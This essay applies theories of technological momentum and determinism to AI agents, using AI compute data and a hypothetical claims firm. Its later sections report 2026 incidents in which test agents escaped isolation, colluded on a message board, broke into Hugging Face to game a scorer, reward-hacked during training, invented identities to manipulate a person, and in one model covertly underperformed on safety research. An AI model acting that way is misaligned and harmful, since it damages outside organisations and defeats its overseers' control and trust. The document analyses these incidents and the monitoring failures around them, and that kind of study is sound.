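Feenberg gives two reasons why large systems are hard to steer. An organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, so its members stop considering alternatives. Systems also absorb parts of their surroundings that might disturb them, as when a large company buys its suppliers or tries to control its workers' unions. Changes outside the system can then make the earlier choices impossible to reverse, as happened when American cities spread out to suit cars. Feenberg concludes that technology in general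 does not determine how people live, but that large systems have "deterministic features".

He advises starting out right, and thinks that countries such as China can study the mistakes of richer countries before they commit themselves. This is sensible advice for cars, which had a century's head start in the West, but less helpful for AI, because no country is decades ahead of the others to serve as a warning. The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting bind in 1980. People cannot foresee a technology's harms while the technology is easy to change, and by the time they can see them, change has become expensive.

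### AI as a large technical system

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) apply Hughes's scheme to AI. They think AI is closer to a railway network than to a general purpose technology, as economists often call it. A general purpose technology is a single invention that spreads through most of the economy. Progress in AI depends on algorithms, chips and data together, and each limits the others. For example, a company that designs a chip for one kind of algorithm may lose its investment when researchers move on to another. AI also relies on older systems, such as the internet and telecommunications.

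On this view, a government has to do more than subsidise invention. It also has to identify the system builders, the parts that are lagging, and the points where the system could still go in different directions. Vannuccini and Prytkova want people to find these points before the system has so much momentum that it is hard to correct.

Some of the details are out of date. In 2021 they listed overspecialised algorithms among the reverse salients, but a single model now writes code, answers letters and books trips. They also criticised the industry's belief in "the bigger the better", because each increase in a model's size brought a smaller gain in accuracy in the two tasks they examined, recognising images and drawing inferences from sentences. Developers made their models bigger anyway. That persistence alone is not evidence of momentum, since large models turned out to be very useful and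 developers may have kept enlarging them for that reason.

Vannuccini and Prytkova are more precise than Feenberg about path dependence, which they separate from momentum. A path-dependent process can depend on chance events and early choices. Momentum comes later, when the system is so large that such events hardly affect it. They call AI a "young" system in which power is still fluid, yet also say it has already gained significant momentum. These statements are compatible only because much of the momentum they describe came from media coverage and investors' expectations. They warned that it could fade if those expectations did. IG Farben's high-pressure plants, by contrast, were still there after interest in cheap petrol from coal had faded.

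### How large AI has become

AI's momentum now comes from large purchases of hardware as well as from expectations. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. The estimates are rough. A typical figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has a range from about two-thirds of its central value to one and a half times that value.

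If the total computing power ever sold also grows at this pace, 2.5-fold in a year, then 60% of it is less than a year old, because everything sold earlier makes up only 1/2.5, or 40%, of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives measured growth of 2.6-fold, which leads to almost the same result. The amount of agents' work that the chips could do grew faster, 4.6-fold, on a measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

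According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia sold $107.6 billion worth of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. These sales made up about 93% of its revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of that year, up from 0.7%.

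The largest sites have grown quickly too. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI found that by June 2025 the largest was a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with the equivalent of 300,000. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX.

The table compares the growth rates. Nvidia's figure comes from Xinhua and the others from Epoch AI. Where a source gave only the doubling time or only the yearly growth, the other is calculated from it. The last two rows combine Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the big data centres.

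| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record computing power at one site | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Record electrical power at one site | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 11 months | 2.1-fold |
| Five firms' capital spending | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Five firms' cash flow from operations | 40 months | 1.2-fold |

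Hughes would also ask how many people have built AI into their work. In mathematics, a quarter of new papers acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, by Epoch AI's count. A four-month-old habit should not be hard to break, but mathematicians who stop using AI may publish more slowly than colleagues who continue.

### Who pays for the growth

The growth rates in the bottom two rows of the table cannot both continue for long. If spending grows 1.70-fold a year and the cash to pay for it grows 1.23-fold, the ratio of spending to cash rises 1.38-fold (1.70/1.23) every year. A company that starts out spending half of its cash flow on buildings and equipment would be spending all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI extrapolated these trends and found that the five firms together would reach that point around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed it, while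 Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion over the twelve months to March 2026, 30% more than a year before. After capital spending, $1.2 billion was left, compared with about $26 billion a year earlier. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds.

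All five firms are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. But the companies building data centres used to depend mainly on their own customers for money, and they increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders, who could change their minds.

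Borrowing adds to the system's momentum, because a firm that has borrowed to build a data centre must pay interest whether or not the chips are busy, and its lenders now also want AI to succeed. But borrowing also makes further growth more fragile. If lenders became nervous, construction could slow within months, even if no customer had stopped using AI.

Analysts seem to expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and almost no growth from then until 2030. The system would still be enormous, with spending of over a trillion dollars a year, but growth would no longer take it in new directions.

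### Can anyone measure momentum in advance?

Momentum is easy to see in hindsight. People chose the familiar examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard, because those technologies lasted. In 2000, photographic film had factories, shops in every town and a century of habit behind it, but most of that was gone in little more than ten years. A defender of Hughes can say that film had less momentum than it seemed, but if survival is the only evidence of a system's momentum, then momentum can't explain why the system survived.

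Predicting the growth of AI has been hard even for people with money at stake. In January 2026, Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of capital spending on AI that year, according to The Next Web. By July they expected about $730 billion, roughly 50% more.

One possible advance measure is what companies have already promised to buy. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, reports that Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia's production costs were roughly $29 billion last quarter, so at that rate the commitments would cover more than three years. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep finding customers. Companies can renegotiate contracts, though, and a supplier may prefer that to a bankrupt customer.

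Another measure is what would happen if people stopped using the technology tomorrow. Vannuccini and Prytkova considered this in 2021 and found that most industries would manage, because the older ways of doing each task were still available and often more reliable. Researchers could repeat the exercise every year by counting how many firms in each industry still have the staff and software to return to the older ways. The result for programming would surely be different today.

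The most direct test would measure momentum as physics does, by how hard and how long one has to push to stop a moving object. If a rise of a fifth in electricity prices led firms to cancel one in ten planned data centres, and a similar rise three years later led them to cancel one in a hundred, that would be good evidence that momentum had grown, even before the final outcome was known. No two shocks are quite alike, so a single comparison would prove little, but several could show a trend.

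### Young and large at the same time

Hughes's scheme applies clearly to systems that are young and small or old and large, but AI agents are young and large. London's electricity suppliers took decades to become hard to change, whereas investment in computing infrastructure doubled as a share of American GDP before most countries had decided who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

AI has momentum partly because mature companies are building it. Sperry had to start new firms because the old ones would not drop their products. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet could pay for AI out of businesses that already had customers, lawyers and influence over governments. AI therefore began with momentum from those businesses, and it is harder to redirect than people might expect from its age.

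A system's size also matters less when its equipment wears out quickly. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* extends Hughes's account to what can happen after momentum, including the possibilities named in its title. American nuclear power went through something like this, and its history suggests that stopping a system's growth is much easier than getting rid of the system. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, but those they already had still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

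The growth of AI might stop in the same way, but what remained would not last as long. A reactor can run for sixty years or more, while AI chips last only several years, and nobody is sure how many. The buildings, power lines and trained staff will outlast the chips. But the owner of a data centre must replace most of its equipment within a decade, and will need willing lenders and a supply of electricity each time.

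## What each account predicts about AI agents

Because AI chips last only several years, people will have repeated chances to change the course of AI. Ellul, Dafoe, Hughes, and Pinch and Bijker would disagree about whether anyone can take those chances. Their theories are about technology in general, so it takes some work to derive testable predictions about AI agents from them.

Two questions from Winner, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, suggest a way to start. He asks what governs a technological society, rather than who does, and whether the same constraints prevail whatever the character of the people in power. If cautious and reckless managers end up using agents in the same way, something other than their character is probably responsible. If they end up using them very differently, that would be evidence against the autonomous technology thesis.

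### A firm that stops checking

Suppose a firm settles small claims for travel insurers. Its AI agent reads each claim and decides whether to pay, and clerks check every decision before it goes out. Each check costs £2. In a thousand claims, the clerks find five overpayments of £300, which the firm would have had to cover, and ten wrongly refused claims, also worth £300 each. Checking costs the firm £2,000 and saves it £1,500. It also gets the claimants £3,000 that they would otherwise have lost, but the firm earns nothing from that.

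Then the firm's rivals stop checking, which lets them charge 50p less per claim and pay within minutes instead of the next day. The firm loses two clients, and its manager stops the checks too. The agent is no better or worse than before, and it has never disobeyed an instruction.

Ellul would say that once someone had worked out that checking lost £500, there was nothing left to decide. He would expect even a firm without rivals to stop checking. On Dafoe's theory, a firm without rivals could keep its clerks for as long as its owners wanted them. The pressure begins when one firm gains an advantage by dropping the checks, and then, as Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, it "will come to all the rest". His theory also explains why the manager ignores the claimants' £3,000, even though counting it would make checking worthwhile, since only the costs a firm bears itself put it at a disadvantage against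 its competitors.

Pinch and Bijker would ask what each group thought the checks were for. The insurers saw them as a delay, the clerks saw them as their jobs, and the claimants mostly didn't know they existed. Where claimants had an association and a good lawyer, the result might be different. For example, a person might have to read every refusal, while payments go out unchecked.

For Hughes, how easily the firm could restore the checks would depend on how long ago it removed them. A month after the change, the clerks still work there and the manager could bring the checks back within days. After five years, this would be harder because the clerks have other jobs, the software no longer has a screen for approving claims, and the firm's contracts promise payment in ten minutes.

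The explanations predict different results if a regulator now orders every firm to bring back the checks. If Dafoe is right, the manager should be relieved, because no rival can gain by skipping them. If the managers all fight the rule anyway because they have come to think that a good claims service is a fast one, that would be a case of Winner's reverse adaptation. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in Mars Hill Audio's excerpt from Winner's book, described technique as turning means into ends, and here speed, once a means of pleasing customers, would have become the goal. If the cost of complying has risen steeply since the first month, that would support Hughes's explanation. More than one explanation can be true, since a manager may welcome the rule and then find that nobody remembers how to check a claim.

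The manager will probably say that the firm had no choice, which may be true of the firm but not of the industry as a whole. Rob Wiblin suggested to Dafoe in an interview that constructivists disliked determinism partly because people use it as an excuse. Dafoe agreed that critics often make this argument, but answered that people who want to change history also need a realistic idea of what is possible. Winner rejects an extreme version of the excuse from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who blamed runaway technology for part of the Nazis' crimes. Winner also quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". This describes the manager's position quite well, though the position is still just as hard to escape.

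### Why a disobedient agent proves little

The claims firm gives up something that many people would have wanted to keep, even though its agent obeys throughout. The autonomous technology thesis therefore does not require disobedience. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own, but this does not count against Winner's argument, which does not depend on that idea.

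Winner treats the rebellious machines of fiction as symbols. In the film *Colossus*, a giant computer takes over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union and has its creator locked up. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* is closer to what worried Winner. People live underground, where a Machine supplies everything they need. They have become too weak to manage without it, and hardly anyone can imagine living differently. One young man who can imagine it complains that people built the Machine "to do our will, but we cannot make it do our will ...". Winner thinks the apparent life of such a machine is human activity that people have handed over and no longer direct. They keep only a "nominal presence", like a manager who signs a weekly report on decisions that nobody has read.

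An agent's disobedience is also not enough to show that technology escapes human control. Suppose the firm tells its agent never to refuse a claim without reading the receipts, and the agent refuses several hundred without reading them. Its developer had rewarded it in training for closing claims quickly. The manager had let it send refusals by itself because an account with narrower permissions would have taken a week to set up. The firm has lost control of this system, but that is evidence of carelessness, and people can be careless while still controlling technology in general. The developer could easily have chosen a different reward and the manager could easily have waited a week, and they may well do so after the complaints come in.

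Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing influence over the world, without always making clear how. In the firm's case, whether this happens depends on what people do next. If they repair or withdraw the agent, they still decide how to use it. If they know about the refusals, cannot prevent them and keep using the agent because everyone else does, the episode supports the thesis. Even then, the important evidence is that they could not stop using the agent, which could also have happened with an obedient agent that had harmful effects.

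If an agent could prevent people from switching it off and were capable enough, losing control of it could lead to people losing control over the course of AI. Ellul would then be right that people no longer direct technology, but for a reason that plays almost no part in his theory.

### Four questions

The table applies the four accounts to four questions. "Silent" means the account gives no answer, and "compatible with either" means neither answer would count against it. The first line under each question combines Ellul and Winner, although Winner's claims are weaker, and some observations that would refute Ellul's claims would not refute his.

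| Question | Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents act against instructions? | Ellul and Winner | Silent on how often. People repair disobedient agents because they are inefficient. | People keep using agents whose disobedience makes them less efficient than the alternatives. |
| | Competition | Firms fix disobedience that costs them money and neglect the rest. | Firms pay to prevent harm to outsiders when no law, customer or rival gives them a reason to. |
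| | Social construction | Silent on how often. Groups dispute what counts as disobedience. | Groups with opposed interests agree on this from the start. |
| | Momentum | Silent on how often. Once agents are widespread, operators repair them rather than give them up. | Operators abandon widespread agents over faults they could repair. |
| Do people hand over decisions, and can they take them back? | Ellul and Winner | They hand them over willingly and later do not want them back. | People take decisions back at a real cost in efficiency, and keep them. |
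| | Competition | They hand them over where rivals do, and can take them back only together. | Firms with costly checks hold their own for years against rivals without them. |
| | Social construction | Some groups do and others refuse. Compatible with either overall result. | Groups with different interests and power all hand over the same decisions. |
| | Momentum | Taking decisions back is easy early and harder later. | It costs no more after ten years than after one. |
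| Does AI converge on one form? | Ellul and Winner | Yes, on the most efficient form. | A clearly less efficient form survives for decades among people who know the better one. |
| | Competition | Yes where pressure is strong, less so where it is weak. | Crowded markets show as much variety as sheltered ones. |
| | Social construction | Several forms at first, then perhaps one. Compatible with either. | The same form wins everywhere, whichever groups take part. |
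| | Momentum | Silent on which form wins. A form that has grown large is hard to replace. | A large system changes its form quickly under slight pressure. |
| Can firms and governments stop or redirect it? | Ellul and Winner | Almost never for moral reasons. | A society gives up a useful kind of agent for moral reasons and keeps to the decision. |
| | Competition | Rarely alone, but possibly together if each can check the others. | An exposed firm or country refuses alone for years and loses nothing. |
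| | Social construction | Yes, if enough people organise. Silent on how much work it takes. | Well-organised groups with ample resources repeatedly change nothing. |
| | Momentum | Yes while the system is young, later only by pressing on many parts at once. | One small measure redirects a large, mature system. |

Three of the accounts do not predict how often agents disobey, so counting incidents will not show which of them is right. The count still matters a great deal to anyone who runs an agent.

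Ellul and Dafoe make similar predictions about competitive markets, so organizations without competitors, such as a land registry, are a better test. If a land registry hands decisions to AI agents as quickly and completely as the claims firms do, that would support Ellul's explanation, provided that a shortage of money wasn't the reason.

Convergence on a common form does not prove that the most efficient design won. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points to the width of railway tracks. An act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard. Politics played a large part in both cases. Whether technologies have converged also depends on what counts as the same form. An engineer could reasonably call two agents the same technology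 because both run a language model in a loop, while a claimant could reasonably disagree because one stops for approval before every payment and the other never does.

Jedlička draws a riskier prediction from the social account. He expects AI to develop and spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, and he criticises forecasts of gradual disempowerment for assuming much the same course everywhere. He would be wrong if all three ended up with the same agents doing the same jobs under the same rules. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues that people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. A society that fails to stop developers from building an agent may still keep the agent out of its courts, and a test would have to examine both choices to detect that.

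### Why the date matters

Hughes and the constructivists both expect organised groups to be able to change a technology while it is young. If a union or a government changes the design of agents while few people depend on them, that supports both accounts and gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A failure at this stage would be more informative. If even well-organised groups cannot redirect agents this early, that would count against both accounts and favour those of Ellul and Dafoe. Hughes differs from the constructivists in expecting the same effort to achieve less once many people depend on agents.

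But the date alone doesn't show how mature a technology is. Agents may be well established in programming while still new in the courts. A defender of momentum could also call every success early and every failure late, so researchers have to choose a measure of maturity before they look at the outcome. For the claims firms, the measure could be the number of weeks needed to restore the checks. The different speeds that Jedlička expects would let researchers compare places where agents are new with places where they are established, in the same year and with the same models. Such places would differ in other ways too, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

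### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people know too little about a new technology's harms to control it well early on, but by the time those harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

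*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds three assumptions behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power. The claims firm casts some doubt on the assumption about knowledge, because Collingridge expected people to learn about a technology's harms as they used it. Only the clerks counted wrong refusals, and the firm has dismissed them. Five years later, the firm may be unable to go back to using clerks and still not know about the harms that would give it a reason to.

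Much of Collingridge's book concerns ways out of this position. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised people to keep several options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. The claims firm could have its clerks check one claim in fifty. For 100,000 claims, this means 2,000 checks, which would cost £4,000 instead of the £200,000 needed to check every claim. With 15 mistakes per thousand claims, the clerks would find about 30. They would miss nearly all the others, but the firm would know roughly how often its agent was wrong and would still employ someone who could recognise its mistakes.

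He also named obstacles besides timing. Competition can lead everyone to improve the same technology instead of trying others, which fits Dafoe's theory. Experts may defend a technology they have committed themselves to. Mistakes are slow to correct when a technology comes in large, expensive units that take years to build. Collingridge found another trap in energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners expected demand to grow and built power stations to be safe. Consumers then used more because the extra supply was there, so the forecast seemed right. The same could happen with agents if companies buy computing power because they expect everyone to use agents, and then have to find uses for it. A forecast of rapid growth that comes true is therefore weak evidence that the growth was inevitable.

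Taken literally, the dilemma implies that people can never control a technology's harms, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since 1980 refutes this. People often understand a new technology's risks early because the causes are old. Chemists, for example, know what a new engine will emit because it still burns fuel. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted, but they did catch up. Aviation is another success, because engineers built in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations run the system. The record is worse where the cause of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability.

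AI agents have some risks of each kind. Overpaying a claim is an old problem that any auditor understands. If whole industries stop checking and their customers get used to it, the effects depend on how people respond, and agents might do an extremely broad range of jobs. The claims firm could probably control its overpayments soon after it noticed them, while the wider effects would fit Collingridge's dilemma much better.

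Sampling also doesn't settle who should see the results. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people any influence when others have more power. In the claims firm, the claimants would be most interested in the number of wrong refusals, but the manager has no commercial reason to tell them.

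## Do AI agents act against the instructions of those who run them?

AI agents sometimes act against their instructions. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, about 700 of its AI agents broke into another company, although their instructions had set them a much narrower task. This case has the most detailed records of any in which agents disobeyed, and we can learn nearly as much from them about the people running the test as about the agents.

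### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got past this isolation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in five days. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6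 Sol, which anyone can use. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents understood the rules. According to Redwood Research, each agent had instructions to use only the intended weakness and a warning that any other approach would fail. Agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably out of bounds, but carried on. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though no person had given any. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

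Within hours of finding each other, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR's investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and breaking into the company did not improve the agents' scores.

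### Why the agents did not give up

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the attack as an extreme case of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scored well, including cheating if it scored well. As with Wiener's bottle factory, the score that OpenAI gave its models did not quite capture what the company wanted.

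OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the internal model. It had asked one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a website that offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself extra permissions, changed the time and was rewarded too. Such probing became more common during at least one training run.

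The difficulty of the tasks made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Since only 22% of the tasks were unsolved, either the estimate is too high or models had already passed some of the impossible tasks by other means.

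OpenAI also let some agents work much longer than its customers' agents can, to measure the most that agents could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board and join in. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official channel, and it thinks this training led them to cooperate through unapproved channels too.

In the hacking tests, OpenAI had asked for attacks of some kind, but agents behaved similarly in other tasks too. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI now wants to reward its models for reporting that they can't open a file or that one is missing.

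### What people at OpenAI knew

The table follows OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so nobody outside the company has checked this part in the same way. Much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, though not necessarily complete.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
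| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff on call traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back online | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
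| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible and said so publicly |

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks. This made sense because the filters would have hidden how good the models were at attacking. But OpenAI also ran the tests without the monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, even though monitoring alone would not have lowered their scores. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

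However, an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June people received an alert and correctly traced its cause, but let the test continue. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI could sense what was happening, but the control loop failed at the decision. Information also did not reach the leaders in charge of the response when the service collapsed in July. They did not realise that agents had been communicating, although one team had seen signs of it in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. That is fair, but better monitoring would not have corrected the decision in June.

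Wiener feared that a machine might act faster than its operators could follow. His fear fits the events of 19 July much better than those of June, when OpenAI had two weeks to act before the break-in. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03. By 14:43, the agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, and staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, they would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents reached the secrets.

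OpenAI's response went well beyond the rule. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, and it later put its largest planned training run on hold. It has required monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. The consequences outside the company include a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and an investigation that the European Commission is preparing.

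### The search for similar cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. That is one run in 23,500, or about 43 in a million, so a rare fault can still occur regularly at a company that runs agents on a large scale.

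These models' actions were much more excusable than those of OpenAI's models. Anthropic had told them to break into a fictional target and had said they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test environment, which belonged to a contractor called Irregular, connected to the internet. In one exercise, the fictional company happened to have the same name as a real one. A model that attacked the real company was following its instructions as well as it could, given what Anthropic had told it.

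The models responded differently to evidence that their target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Early on it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest of the three, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped on its own after working out that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement but warns against concluding much from three cases.

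Only two of the three organisations had replied when Anthropic published its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the search, the intrusions might have gone undetected.

Other developers reported similar incidents. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, also in an Irregular test, had mistaken a real website for its fictional target. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during testing by Irregular. Google said that its model stopped each time after determining that it had reached a real company.

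The incidents in these reports share a cause. All four developers hired the same contractor, whose test environment had a connection that should not have been there. When many developers rely on one supplier, its mistake becomes a mistake by all of them, as a common decision-maker's would in the example of the ten developers. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the models than four independent failures would be, though they are good evidence that the industry has few independent safeguards.

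In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a different kind of incident, from a test it had begun in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access and told them which simulated networks they could attack, but hadn't specified how they could use the internet. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. Nobody was harmed. The institute detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour, so people running such a test can regain control quickly if they are watching and ready to stop it.

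### Escape or negligence?

OpenAI describes its agents' behaviour as "misaligned", while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure. The descriptions differ partly because OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, while Anthropic's found an open connection. But they also suggest different remedies. Anthropic's description reflects much better on its product, because a misconfigured test calls for checking a contractor's work rather than changing how models are trained.

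In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's first announcement was more publicity than apology. His suspicion is reasonable, because announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. But the desire for publicity does not explain the detailed account OpenAI published in August, because few companies would advertise a product by admitting that their staff had seen the warning signs and let the test go on.

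Hutchins also pointed out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly. OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents wrote that they were doing so, but the appeals court in Amazon's case held that an agent is a tool and not a person under the main American anti-hacking law. If other courts agree, it may turn out that nobody did it knowingly. Pinch and Bijker would expect the groups involved to argue about what happened, and these groups do, but the agents' written reasoning makes it hard to maintain that the agents misunderstood the rules.

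Dafoe's theory predicts that firms fix the disobedience that costs them money and neglect the rest. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found that agents had taken over one of its services, as a firm racing its competitors might well do, but it may also have needed those two days to rebuild a server. Google's conduct fits the theory better. Willison (2026) notes that Google learned of its incidents in July and told the public only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked. Google's explanation was that its model had done no harm. Anthropic, by contrast, searched for unreported intrusions and published what it found. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, even if Anthropic also hoped to look responsible compared with OpenAI.

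The records were too long for METR and Redwood Research to read in full, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, search and summarise them. They say that it made mistakes and was often too charitable to the agents, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also say that they could not have done the work in the time available without it. This may be the best example here of Ellul's claim that people answer the problems of technique with more technique. It could also support Hughes's argument, since people were already relying on agents to find out what agents had done.

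OpenAI lost control of a system for about eleven days. It missed good opportunities to prevent this, so "negligence" is the better word for what happened up to 7 July. From 8 July, "escape" is more accurate, because the agents were acting against their instructions without anyone at OpenAI knowing. But staff were able to stop the agents once they tried, and they later shut down the model as well. The technology would be autonomous in Ellul's or Winner's sense only if OpenAI could not have given up the model, or no longer wanted to.

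### Tests and ordinary use

All these incidents happened in tests, with reduced safeguards. Customers instead get a model with standing instructions to stay within bounds, and sometimes a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym under conditions closer to those customers have and found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

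A hundredfold reduction is large, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If one agent in ten would attack an outside system under test conditions, the reduction would leave one in a thousand, and a company that gave agents 50,000 such tasks a month could still expect fifty attempts. Ordinary work should lead to far fewer, because customers seldom ask for an impossible break-in. But they do ask for other things that can't be done, usually without realising it, and the agent with the unusable spreadsheet had not been asked to attack anything.

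OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, all at once. This is true of the attack as a whole, but these conditions may coincide more often in future, since companies sell persistence as a feature and increasingly have agents work in teams.

AI agents have also disobeyed in less obvious ways during everyday work. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they used it for AI safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research.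 An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

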